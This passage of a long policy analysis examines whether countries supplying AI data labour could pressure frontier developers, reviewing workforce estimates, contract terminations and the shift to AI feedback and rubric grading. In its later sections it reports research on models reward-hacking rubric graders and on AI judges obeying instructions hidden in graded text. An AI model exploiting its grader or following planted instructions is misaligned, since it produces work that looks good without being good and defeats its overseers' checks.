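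Kandpal and Raffel make a good argument that developers owe something to a great many writers, but it doesn't help a supplier government much. Their estimate covers the text a model is first trained on, not the later labelling and ranking, and it has no breakdown by country. More importantly, the writers have already published their work and the developers have already copied it. Even for new text, Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that developers' scrapers routinely ignore websites' requests not to be scraped. Data work is a much smaller contribution, but people have to keep doing it, so a government could at least try to stop it.

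### Counting the workers

Estimates of the workforce run from a few dozen people to millions, largely because they count different things.

GIZ refers to millions of data workers worldwide, concentrated in the Global South. It counts people who draw boxes around objects for self-driving cars, transcribe speech and moderate social media. It also reports that the Philippines has tens of thousands of moderators working for Western platforms. These moderators mostly decide what may stay on a site. Their decisions can help train automatic filters, but few of the moderators are likely to be training a frontier language model.

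*AI Labor in Asia* (Teerakowitkajorn, 2025), citing a Tech Global Institute report, says that outsourcing firms whose tasks range from moderation to annotation employ "millions" in India and the Philippines. That figure seems to count everyone at those firms, not only data workers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* found 17 major firms operating across 43 of Africa's 55 countries. It surveyed 81 workers but gives no total for the workforce.

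Even a single firm's headcount can easily include people who don't do language work. Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop language work and content moderation and concentrate on computer vision. A count of Kenyan data workers would still include its Nairobi staff, but most of them would presumably be labelling images.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | About three dozen | Sama employees in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI in 2021–22 |
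| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | Contractors of several nationalities who made InstructGPT's training data |
| Perrigo | About 200 | Jobs lost in Nairobi when Sama gave up moderating for Facebook |
| GIZ | Tens of thousands | Moderators in the Philippines who work for Western platforms |
| Teerakowitkajorn | "Millions" | People whom outsourcing firms employ in India and the Philippines |
| GIZ | Millions | Data workers of every kind, worldwide |

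Only the two smallest figures definitely count people working for a frontier developer, and both are more than four years old.

The spending estimate gives a rough ceiling on the number of jobs. If the whole $10 billion had gone on labour at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, it would have bought 800 million hours, or 400,000 full-time jobs. The true number at that rate must be far lower, because a lot of the money went on experts, software and fees. More people than that could be involved, since many people on task platforms work only a few hours a week and some platforms charge less than Sama did, but millions of people can't be making a living from training frontier models.

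### What each country's share might be

The same arithmetic can test the assumption that one country does a fifth of the work. A fifth of $10 billion is $2 billion, which would pay 80,000 full-time workers $12.50 an hour for a year.

That looks implausible for Kenya. The country is one of Africa's main hubs for data work, and its workers contributed to ChatGPT, but the OpenAI project that Perrigo documented employed only a few dozen people. If 5,000 Kenyans worked full-time for frontier developers, they would bring in about $125 million a year, a little over 1 percent of total spending. Kenya's share of spending is probably a few percent at most, though its share of the hours worked could be several times higher.

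The evidence that workers do a large share of the labelling is stronger for the Philippines than for India or Kenya. Of the three nationalities, only Filipinos appeared in significant numbers in the InstructGPT survey, and GIZ describes workers in the Philippines developing expertise in particular kinds of annotation on specialised platforms. There is no evidence of how many of them work on language models.

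India could supply 80,000 workers more easily than Kenya or the Philippines because it has a big outsourcing industry, widespread English and many graduates. Uber has started a pilot in twelve Indian cities in which its drivers label data and do other digital tasks. But there is no good evidence on whether 80,000 Indians are employed on frontier models.

A developer might need a particular country for its languages. A company that wants its model to answer well in Swahili, Tagalog or Hindi needs people who speak those languages. However, many of those speakers live abroad, and InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English despite very little training data in them. A developer might also care less about a delay in improving its model's Tagalog than about a delay to the whole model.

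These estimates are imprecise mainly because of secrecy. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, and TIME could not establish whether OpenAI had used any besides Sama for the toxic-text work. Other developers presumably have similar reasons for secrecy, since rivals could learn a good deal about what a developer was training its next model to do from a list of its contractors and their tasks. The contractors' published revenue figures are not broken down by where their workers live.

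Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with far more data in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to extract the relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They note that public documents leave out private deals. Their map also links organisations, so a contract between OpenAI and Scale AI would appear as a link between two American companies even if all the labellers were in Manila.

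Asking workers doesn't settle the question either, because they may not know whether they are working for a frontier developer. People at GIZ's African consultation described several layers of subcontracting and said that firms don't tell workers what the data is for. Non-disclosure agreements also discourage workers from talking about what they do know.

A supplier government could find out more than a researcher can, because it can require outsourcing firms in its territory to report their clients and hours worked. But the client on the invoice may be another contractor, and the reports would miss most of the work that goes through task platforms. Without better figures, a government that threatened to stop the work would have to guess how much the developer stood to lose, while the developer would have a much better idea.

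## How easily can data work be moved to another country or contractor?

A developer's loss from a stoppage depends mostly on how quickly it can get the same work done elsewhere. Companies rarely discuss this, but at least six data-work arrangements have ended abruptly since 2022, and most of the clients seem to have replaced the work without much trouble. Nobody has reported that any of these breaks delayed a model, although a developer would have little reason to announce a delay. Most of the evidence is about changing contractors, and a government that stopped the work across a whole country would force a bigger change.

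### From the developer to the worker

A developer designs a task, such as ranking answers to medical questions, and pays a vendor to find people to do it. The vendor may employ them in an office, sign them up through a task platform or pass the work to another company. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Brookings cites an investigation that found that Kenyans working on the task platform Remotasks did not know Scale AI owned it.

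Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, cites figures showing almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. It links at least 30 intermediaries to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva worked from public sources, so the real numbers are probably higher. Her sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

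Silva reports that a single client can provide between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. If Google divided its data work equally among 15 vendors, losing one would reduce its supply by about 7 percent. Appen, one of the larger vendors, acknowledges that its customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities".

A developer with many vendors may still find it hard to leave a country, because several of those vendors may hire there. Twenty of the 30 intermediaries have their headquarters in the United States, but many vendors recruit worldwide. If ten of Google's 15 vendors hired mainly in the Philippines, a stoppage there would hit all ten at once. Silva does not break down the vendors' workforces by country, so her map doesn't show how common this is.

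The client often owns the tools as well. A night-shift worker at Sama, whom Arends calls Grace, labelled data in Meta's software, which also tracked her bathroom breaks. Sama supplied only the attendance system. A client can move this kind of work by sending the tasks to someone else. It may still have to recruit and train people, but it doesn't have to rebuild a factory.

### Who ended the work

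| Date | Who ended it | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Sama | Labelling toxic text for OpenAI | About three dozen workers |
| Early 2023 | Sama | Moderating Facebook for Meta | About 200 jobs |
| 2024 | Google | Appen's work on the model now called Gemini | About 30% of Appen's revenue |
| March 2024 | Remotasks | Platform tasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan | Thousands of accounts |
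| From June 2025 | Google, OpenAI and others | Scale AI's data work | About $150 million a year from Google |
| April 2026 | Meta | Sama's labelling, including smart-glasses footage | 1,108 redundancies |

In four of the six cases, the client or platform chose to leave, which probably makes moving look easier than it would be in a dispute with a government. A client can leave when it is convenient and a replacement is ready, whereas a government seeking a concession would act when the developer needed the workers most.

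### Language-model work

Sama's break with OpenAI is the closest case to a supplier refusing work on a frontier model over its content. According to a 2023 TIME investigation, Sama pulled out eight months early, after OpenAI had asked for images that included illegal categories. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) recounts that most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs. By the time Sama left, OpenAI had paid about three-quarters of the contracts' value and presumably had a similar share of the labels. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sama could withhold only the labels it had not yet delivered, and OpenAI could manage without them.

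Appen's workers in the United States were helping to train the model that became Gemini. After complaints and organising, they won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. Silva reports that Appen had to cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees, while Google went on releasing new versions of Gemini. Silva doesn't establish whether the pay rise led Google to end the contract.

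GlobalLogic is another American subcontractor that helps to train Gemini. AFP (2025) reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs there in September 2025, after several had complained about pay. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the research group TechEquity published a union survey of 160 data workers in the United States, which also found poor conditions like those in the Global South. Developers therefore already buy similar work in the United States, which gives them an alternative even if every supplier country refused to deal.

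Using American workers instead is not necessarily very expensive. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and Appen's American workers earned only 16 percent more than that after their raise, though Appen's own charges were added to the wage. If a vendor charged twice the wage, the American work would cost about 130 percent more than Sama's. That difference would roughly limit what all the supplier countries together could extract, in higher prices and safety conditions, for ordinary labelling. The limit for one country would be much lower.

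Scale AI lost clients because they no longer trusted its ownership. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of the company. Google quickly moved to cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. Google had provided about $150 million of Scale's revenue, or a fifth of the total. OpenAI left too. However, a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had already begun to wind the work down. A month after Meta's announcement, Scale said it would cut 14 percent of its workforce: 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

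Rivals such as Mercor grew very quickly in the following months, and some of that growth probably came from Scale's former clients. Those clients changed contractors, but the work may have stayed in the same countries. A freelancer in Manila who lost Google tasks on Scale's platform could have picked up similar ones on a competitor's. A Philippine ban would have covered both platforms, at least in law.

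The closure of Remotasks is better evidence of how easily work can be moved between countries. Scale launched the platform in 2017 to build a global pool of workers, according to the Pulitzer Center. In March 2024 it shut out workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) quotes the email to Kenyan workers, which gave 8 March as the closing date and told them they were already off their projects. Remotasks also blocked new sign-ups in India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland, according to Gold's Computerworld summary of a Rest of World investigation.

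A spokesperson gave "enhanced security protocols" as the reason. CBS News noted that workers had started to complain publicly at about that time. Okinyi (2024), who had worked on the platform and interviewed others who had, describes earlier events in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*. In December 2023, AirTM, which handled the workers' pay, announced that it was investigating money from Remotasks. It later froze accounts and returned the funds to Remotasks, saying that workers had obtained them improperly. The workers dispute this. The sequence suggests that concern about fraud had been building for months, though the complaints may also have contributed to the closure.

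Political support didn't protect the Kenyan workers. Pulse Kenya reported that President William Ruto met a Remotasks user in January 2024 and told the user's story at a summit in Dubai in February. Scale left Kenya within weeks. Leaving didn't seem to hurt the company, which was reportedly negotiating an investment that would value it at $13 billion, 80 percent more than before.

Remotasks workers wrote text and helped train AI models, but they also labelled other data, such as laser scans for self-driving cars. Nobody outside Scale knows what share of the language work came from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. If it was as little as 5 percent, the closure there shows little about what would happen if the Philippines or India stopped supplying it.

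### Moderation and smart glasses

One of Meta's two breaks with Sama concerned moderating Facebook, and the other concerned labelling images and video from smart glasses to train Meta's systems to interpret them. Neither job involves ranking or writing a language model's answers, but the cases are still relevant because Meta is a frontier developer and journalists covered both breaks closely.

In January 2023, Sama said it would stop moderating content, saying it needed "more efficient and streamlined" operations. It continued until March so that Meta's new contractor, the Luxembourg firm Majorel, could take over. About 1,500 Sama staff kept labelling data for Meta, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta closes East African content moderation hub run by Sama*.

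Meta's moderation later moved from Nairobi to Accra, Ghana, reportedly through the outsourcing company Teleperformance, according to the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish. The work should have been hard to move because it depended on local knowledge. The Nairobi office handled posts from the region, including ones about the civil conflict in Ethiopia, and a moderator who doesn't know the languages or the politics could easily miss a call to violence. But some of Sama's staff in Nairobi had depended on work permits to stay in the region, so some of the expertise had presumably come from other countries, and a contractor could bring such workers to Accra too.

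Meta's second break began in late February 2026, when Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten in Sweden reported that workers in Kenya were viewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses that showed people undressing and using the toilet. Meta replied that it sometimes used contractors to review what people shared with its AI, as its privacy policy said, and that it filtered the data first. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) reports that American customers filed a class action on 4 March.

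Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the story appeared. On 16 April, Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom had worked on the Meta contract. It had tried and failed to persuade Meta to save the jobs, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026).

Meta said it had paused the work while it looked into the claims, then ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. Meta did not say which standards, and Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* also quotes Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who accused Meta of enforcing "standards of secrecy" against workers who had spoken out, an accusation Meta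 has not answered.

Another worker, given the pseudonym Kamau in Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, says Sama told staff that contracts would last only a month or two from the start of 2026, instead of a year. Many contracts had not been renewed since January, and he thinks the frustration led one or more former workers to talk to journalists. So the project may already have been shrinking. The leak still looks like the most likely trigger, since Meta says it paused the work because of the claims, and the standard it had in mind could well be confidentiality.

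Meta managed without these workers for weeks before it cancelled the contract, so it either had other people doing the work or didn't need it urgently. Where the tasks went afterwards is unknown, though some may have gone to machines. A rough estimate suggests that replacing the workers would have been cheap. Grace earned about $230 a month before tax, and 1,108 people on her pay would earn about $3 million a year. If Meta paid Sama $12.50 an hour for full-time work, its bill would have been about $28 million a year, and paying 25 percent more for workers elsewhere would have added $7 million.

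The loss fell on workers in Nairobi. Vota describes a randomised trial of 1,115 young people there who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got the training and a referral to Sama's delivery centre earned 37 percent more a month than the comparison group. Those who got only the training showed no gain in earnings after two and a half years, so the skills were evidently worth little without the job. In June 2026, Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association said in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) that the association was looking for new employers to set up after the summer but had not yet found any.

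*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors. A government that regulates data work through outsourcing firms depends on those firms staying in business. Sama was probably the best-known such firm in Kenya, and it lost most of its Nairobi work over a dispute that Meta could treat as a problem with one supplier.

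Meta's break with Sama and Google's break with Scale both seem to have been over confidentiality. If a government's safety conditions asked outsourcing firms to report what a developer was testing or training, the developer might leave for the same reason. It would be less likely to leave over a condition it could meet by publishing something itself.

### Workers who stay after a platform leaves

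After Scale AI shut Remotasks in Kenya, some Kenyans kept working for the company under other people's names. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform, where people train language models. For example, someone with a Spanish identity document and phone number opens an account, or lets a trader open it. A worker in Kenya then logs in through a residential proxy, which makes their internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. Platforms find this harder to detect than an ordinary VPN. The worker and the account's owner split the pay.

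AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Romanian account owner who would pay workers 40 percent of the earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the work with them, and all said they could get around the location block. One was training language models on a Canadian's account and kept half the pay. Another had worked on an Italian account. A man who said he managed a team complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters separately paid $100 for an account they never received, so the sellers' claims deserve some suspicion. Outlier said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

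Workers would evade a government's ban in the same way. If Kenya barred its residents from working for a developer that had refused a safety condition, some would keep working by posing as Canadians or Italians. The developer would keep some of its labour, and Kenya could no longer track the income. The platform could catch these workers more easily than the government could, but it would have little reason to try hard while its client still wanted their work. To enforce the ban, the government might also end up punishing its own poorest workers.

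The evidence doesn't show how much work would continue through borrowed accounts after a ban. One WhatsApp group for trading accounts had about 1,000 members, and one trader claimed to get ten new accounts a day. Even if many more people traded accounts, it would be hard to run a large, carefully supervised project through them. A ban would probably cut the supply of work substantially without ending it.

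Informal recruitment also weakens governments' control, because they can't attach conditions to work they can't see. Chinese AI companies hire Kenyans through WhatsApp, without contracts, to label video for about $5.42 per shift of up to 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*. These buyers could still make Kenya slightly less dependent on American clients.

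### What would be harder to move

Work that requires a particular language is the most obvious exception, especially for languages like Kikuyu or Cebuano, whose speakers mostly live in one country. But what the developer earns from such a language limits the government's leverage. Suppose its speakers bring in $20 million a year and poor answers would drive away a tenth of that revenue. Losing the workers would cost the developer $2 million a year, and the threat of that loss would not persuade it to spend a month on testing before a global release.

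Withholding this work could also harm the country's own people. If a government stopped people from labelling threats or dangerous medical advice in Kikuyu, AI models would probably become less safe for Kikuyu speakers first.

Some tasks require people in particular countries. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project that bought images of identity documents from people in the United States, Argentina, Brazil, India, the Philippines and Mexico. It paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. Only Filipinos can supply Philippine passports, but the client was buying from six countries and could probably have managed without one of them. The low pay for Filipinos suggests that being hard to replace gave them little individual bargaining power.

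Local legal and medical knowledge may give a country more influence. A developer that wants to sell a legal assistant in Kenya needs people who know how Kenyan courts work, and a government has more control over licensed lawyers and doctors than over anonymous freelancers. But the developer could release its main model on time and delay the Kenyan product, or accept worse answers in it. Dias gives an example of a client accepting poor work. Brazilians earned $3.50 an hour checking posts for Meta through Appen, including posts about politics and devastating floods. They had little time or guidance and often asked ChatGPT for the answers. There is no public case of a developer holding back a model because it lacked local experts.

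Security clearance requirements make work harder to move, but they usually keep it in the country that buys it. Scale AI won an agreement worth up to $249 million to serve the US Department of Defense, the Pulitzer Center reports. Work on classified material would normally go to cleared Americans, which gives Kenya or the Philippines no leverage. Less sensitive military work is sometimes done abroad. Appen was among the suppliers to a secret US military unit, and Dias cites an investigation that found African gig workers had contributed without knowing it.

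Short deadlines could help a supplier government most. In the earlier example, the break-even point was a delay of about 23 days. In the 2023 moderation handover, Sama gave notice in January and worked until March, so Meta had roughly two months to bring in a new contractor for a job that about 200 people had done. If Meta needed all of that time, an immediate stoppage would have left a gap of well over 23 days.

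Moderation, however, has to continue every day, while a developer needs new labels only at certain points in training. To put pressure on a developer, a stoppage would have to come at one of those points and involve workers whom the developer's other vendors couldn't quickly match. These would most likely be specialists who had already learned a project's grading rules. No supplier in these cases tried such a stoppage. Sama gave Meta time to replace it in 2023, and it had already delivered most of its work for OpenAI when it left in 2022.

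## Can AI feedback and specialists replace large annotation workforces?

A developer that loses its data workers in one country can hire in another, but it may also be able to do without them. Since 2022, developers have come to get much of their training signal from models and automatic checks, and they now spend more of their money on fewer, highly paid people. Automation would help a developer even if every supplier country refused to provide workers at once, leaving it nowhere else to hire. Automation raises η, the elasticity of demand for data work as a whole, and so limits what even a united group of suppliers could gain.

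### Models that judge other models

AI feedback uses most of the process that produced InstructGPT, but a model rather than a person compares the answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this method to train an assistant to handle harmful requests without any human labels of harm.

1. They collected 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest.
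2. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, often harmfully. It then criticised its own answer against a written principle and rewrote it, four times per prompt. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one, guided by one of 16 principles picked at random.
4. A reward model learned from those choices and from 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness that people had made. Reinforcement learning then went ahead as usual.

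Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison was slightly unfair to the human labels because the earlier labellers had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Training with AI feedback for too long also made the model preachy, and it began adding stock reassurances to its replies.

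Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google then compared the two kinds of feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained some models on people's choices and others on the choices of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Human judges compared both with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline 71 percent of the time and the human-feedback model 73 percent of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference between the AI-feedback and human-feedback models was statistically significant. Judges rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback model and 64 percent for the baseline.

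Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The order of the two answers could affect which one the labelling model chose, so they asked for each judgement twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. The models they trained were small, and most literate adults could do the labelling, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary annotation than about annotation in medicine or law.

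### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer without human judgment. It can compare a number with the correct solution, run code against a set of tests, or verify each step of a formal proof. The model gets a reward if the answer passes.

The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward, r, for being correct and in the right format. Training then adjusted the model according to how each answer compared with the others:

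advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. Without human examples of how to reason, the model improved its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

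That model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. To make the version it released, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model had chosen the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe.

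People still have to supply the problems and the tests, but developers can reuse a test on every later model. This weakens a supplier's influence, since a developer that owns a good set of tests has less reason to buy more. It still needs harder problems once its models can solve the old ones.

### One rubric, thousands of answers

Automated grading covers the many tasks where an answer is neither a matter of taste nor simply right or wrong. An expert writes a rubric and a model applies it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. The reward is the combined weight of the good things an answer contains and the bad things it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the rubric's criteria.

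For a question about treating a burn, a doctor might write a rubric that gives 5 points for recommending cool running water, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 4 for not recommending butter. An answer that recommends water, doesn't say when to see a doctor and doesn't mention butter earns (5 + 0 + 4) / 12, or 0.75. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a rubric with only one criterion, such as "the final number is 42", is the same as a checkable task.

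Models now write some rubrics too. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in these rubrics that a model in training would otherwise learn to exploit.

### Where AI graders fall short

Automated graders often come close to experts, partly because experts disagree so much. On *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real work tasks, experts took over an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as graders of five kinds of medical reasoning.

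| Work being graded | Best AI grader's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with one another | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from many occupations | 66% | 71% | *GDPval* |
| Emergency-department cases | 91% | 88% | Buckley and colleagues |
| NEJM Healer cases | 82% | 77% | Buckley and colleagues |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 68% | 67% | Buckley and colleagues |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 87% | 92% | Buckley and colleagues |
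| Decisions about treatment | 84% | 95% | Buckley and colleagues |

The medical rows somewhat overstate how well the graders perform, because they show only the best of the three models for each task. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with doctors 68 percent of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 did so only 28 to 30 percent of the time. Without doctors' judgments to compare against, a developer wouldn't know which model to trust.

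Finding out would not take many doctors, though. Buckley and colleagues trained a much smaller model on two to 46 doctor-scored cases per task. Its agreement with doctors then matched or exceeded their agreement with one another on three of the five tasks. For the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers raised its agreement from 46 to 61 percent. If each answer took ten minutes to score, one doctor could score them all in about two days.

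The evidence from law is more mixed. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 graded German public-law exams about as consistently as people did, but it was much less reliable on criminal law. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether an AI grader could replace a human expert on German legal problems, and the grader passed on human-written answers but failed on model-written ones. The comparison used only one expert, which is a weak benchmark, but the failure matters because the answers graded in training all come from models. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, notes that AI judges also favour long answers, give different marks on different runs and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. It concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to make automatic graders agree with human ones.

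These biases grow more serious in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

During training, a model can often raise its score more easily by exploiting its grader's bias than by improving. At regular points in training, Mahmoud and colleagues asked three stronger models to check the rubric criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. With a cheap grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Even with the strong grader, judges who worked without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The researchers work for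 Scale AI, which sells human data, but their results fit what others have found about AI judges.

AI models that grade text are probably least reliable in languages with little text online. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed research on this use of AI and found that only 33 of the 650 papers mentioning it dealt with multilingual settings or such languages. Those 33 papers had inconsistent results, and many relied on a single AI judge. Annotators who speak Kikuyu or Cebuano are therefore harder to replace with AI than those who speak English, but AI developers earn too little from these languages to give the governments of the countries where they are spoken much influence.

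### The market for specialists

Developers' spending on expensive human judgement has grown, which suggests that AI judges are not yet good enough to replace it. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, according to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese feature that draws on the company's fundraising documents. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor's chief executive announced the round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) and argued that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He has an obvious interest in that claim, but Mercor's revenue supports it so far.

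Mercor's contractors include doctors, lawyers, programmers and financiers, who earn up to $100 an hour, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider. In research for investors, Sacra estimates that the contractors earn more than $85 an hour on average and that more than 30,000 are active each week. Surge, Turing and Handshake compete with Mercor.

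By these figures, Mercor's 30,000 contractors do the work of about 4,600 full-time employees. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $409 million for the half-year. At $85 an hour, that buys 4.8 million hours of work, or about six hours a week per person. Clients paid about $128 for each hour, roughly ten times what OpenAI paid Sama.

Much of this money probably goes to people in rich countries, since an American developer selling to American hospitals and law firms will usually want experts who know American practice. But Indian workers can compete for tasks in mathematics and programming, which are the same everywhere. According to Contrary Research, Mercor began by matching Indian programmers with American start-ups over WhatsApp, and within months it had 100,000 users in 25 countries. It is unclear how many of its contractors live in India today.

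Some work needs people in India. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* reports that the company recruited 261 experts from across the country for IndQA, a test of how well models understand Indian languages and culture, and that they produced 2,278 questions in 12 languages. The experts also wrote the grading criteria, and OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*. The Indian government could have stopped the project, but OpenAI would have lost only a test of Indian languages and could still have released its next model on time. India is also ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to OpenAI's page, and that probably gives the country more influence than the 261 experts do.

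### Harder to replace, but fewer of them

Specialists are harder to replace than labellers, which would seem to help India. But Mercor gets 91 percent of its income from clients like OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is at least as exposed as they are, although the title of 周's article describes it as able to hold them by the throat. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. Mercor kept growing without Meta, and Meta evidently managed without Mercor for about four months.

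Mercor also has a large reserve of workers, with more than 300,000 professionals in its pool by Sacra's count, about ten times the number active in a given week. If Indians did a fifth of the hours, replacing them would take the equivalent of about 900 full-time workers. Many in the reserve will lack the right skills, and newcomers need time to learn a project's rules, so a sudden withdrawal of Indian workers could still delay a developer by some weeks. The developer could also use AI graders, which would only need to be good enough to keep training going until new experts arrived.

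Developers can already buy AI labels for a tenth of the price of human ones, so they presumably still pay people for the labels they don't trust models to produce. Losing those labels would hurt developers more than losing average ones. This helps suppliers of experts, but does little for a country whose workers mostly rank ordinary English answers, because those labels are the easiest to automate. Kenya's position has therefore probably weakened, and so has the Philippines' to the extent that its workers do general annotation. India may have gained some influence per worker, but it probably receives a smaller share of developers' spending than it would if they still relied on mass labelling.

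Specialists may find buyers other than frontier developers. Mercor expects foundation-model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from start-ups and large companies that want models tested or adapted to their work, 茄子 reported. Experts with such clients could more easily refuse a frontier developer.

### Would a stoppage make models less safe?

Withholding data work might undermine the safety a supplier government is trying to protect, because data workers also label harmful text and test safeguards. R1-Zero improved at mathematics and coding without human labels. During a stoppage, a developer could therefore keep improving its model's coding, including its ability to write code for breaking into computers, while losing some of the people who check how the model responds to dangerous requests. The supplier country's own citizens would be exposed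 to the resulting risks.

Bai and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2022. They noted that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed, and these systems could fail in unforeseen ways. They also saw a benefit, since developers might no longer need many people to do the unpleasant work of provoking a model.

A stoppage would make models less useful as well as less safe. In the Constitutional AI experiment, people supplied all the helpfulness comparisons and none of the harm comparisons, so a stoppage would have reduced the assistant's helpfulness far more than its harmlessness. Customers notice an unhelpful assistant at once, which would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to settle. Lee and colleagues similarly found that AI feedback beat human feedback on harmlessness but only equalled it on helpfulness.

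That reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. By 2025, DeepSeek was using a model to judge helpfulness too, so a developer cut off from ordinary annotators could keep its assistant reasonably pleasant. It would still lose usefulness, mostly in professional work such as medicine and law, where it relies on experts' rubrics. Bad rubrics are also a safety problem, because a model that learns to satisfy a careless grader may confidently give wrong medical advice.

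Finding problems nobody has thought of looks like the hardest safety work to automate. A model can generate thousands of attacks that resemble examples it has seen, as Anthropic's did for three-quarters of its prompts. It is less clear that a model would anticipate the new things bored or malicious users will try. Human labels for known kinds of harm are easier to replace, so the argument that a work stoppage endangers the public applies mainly to stoppages by testers.

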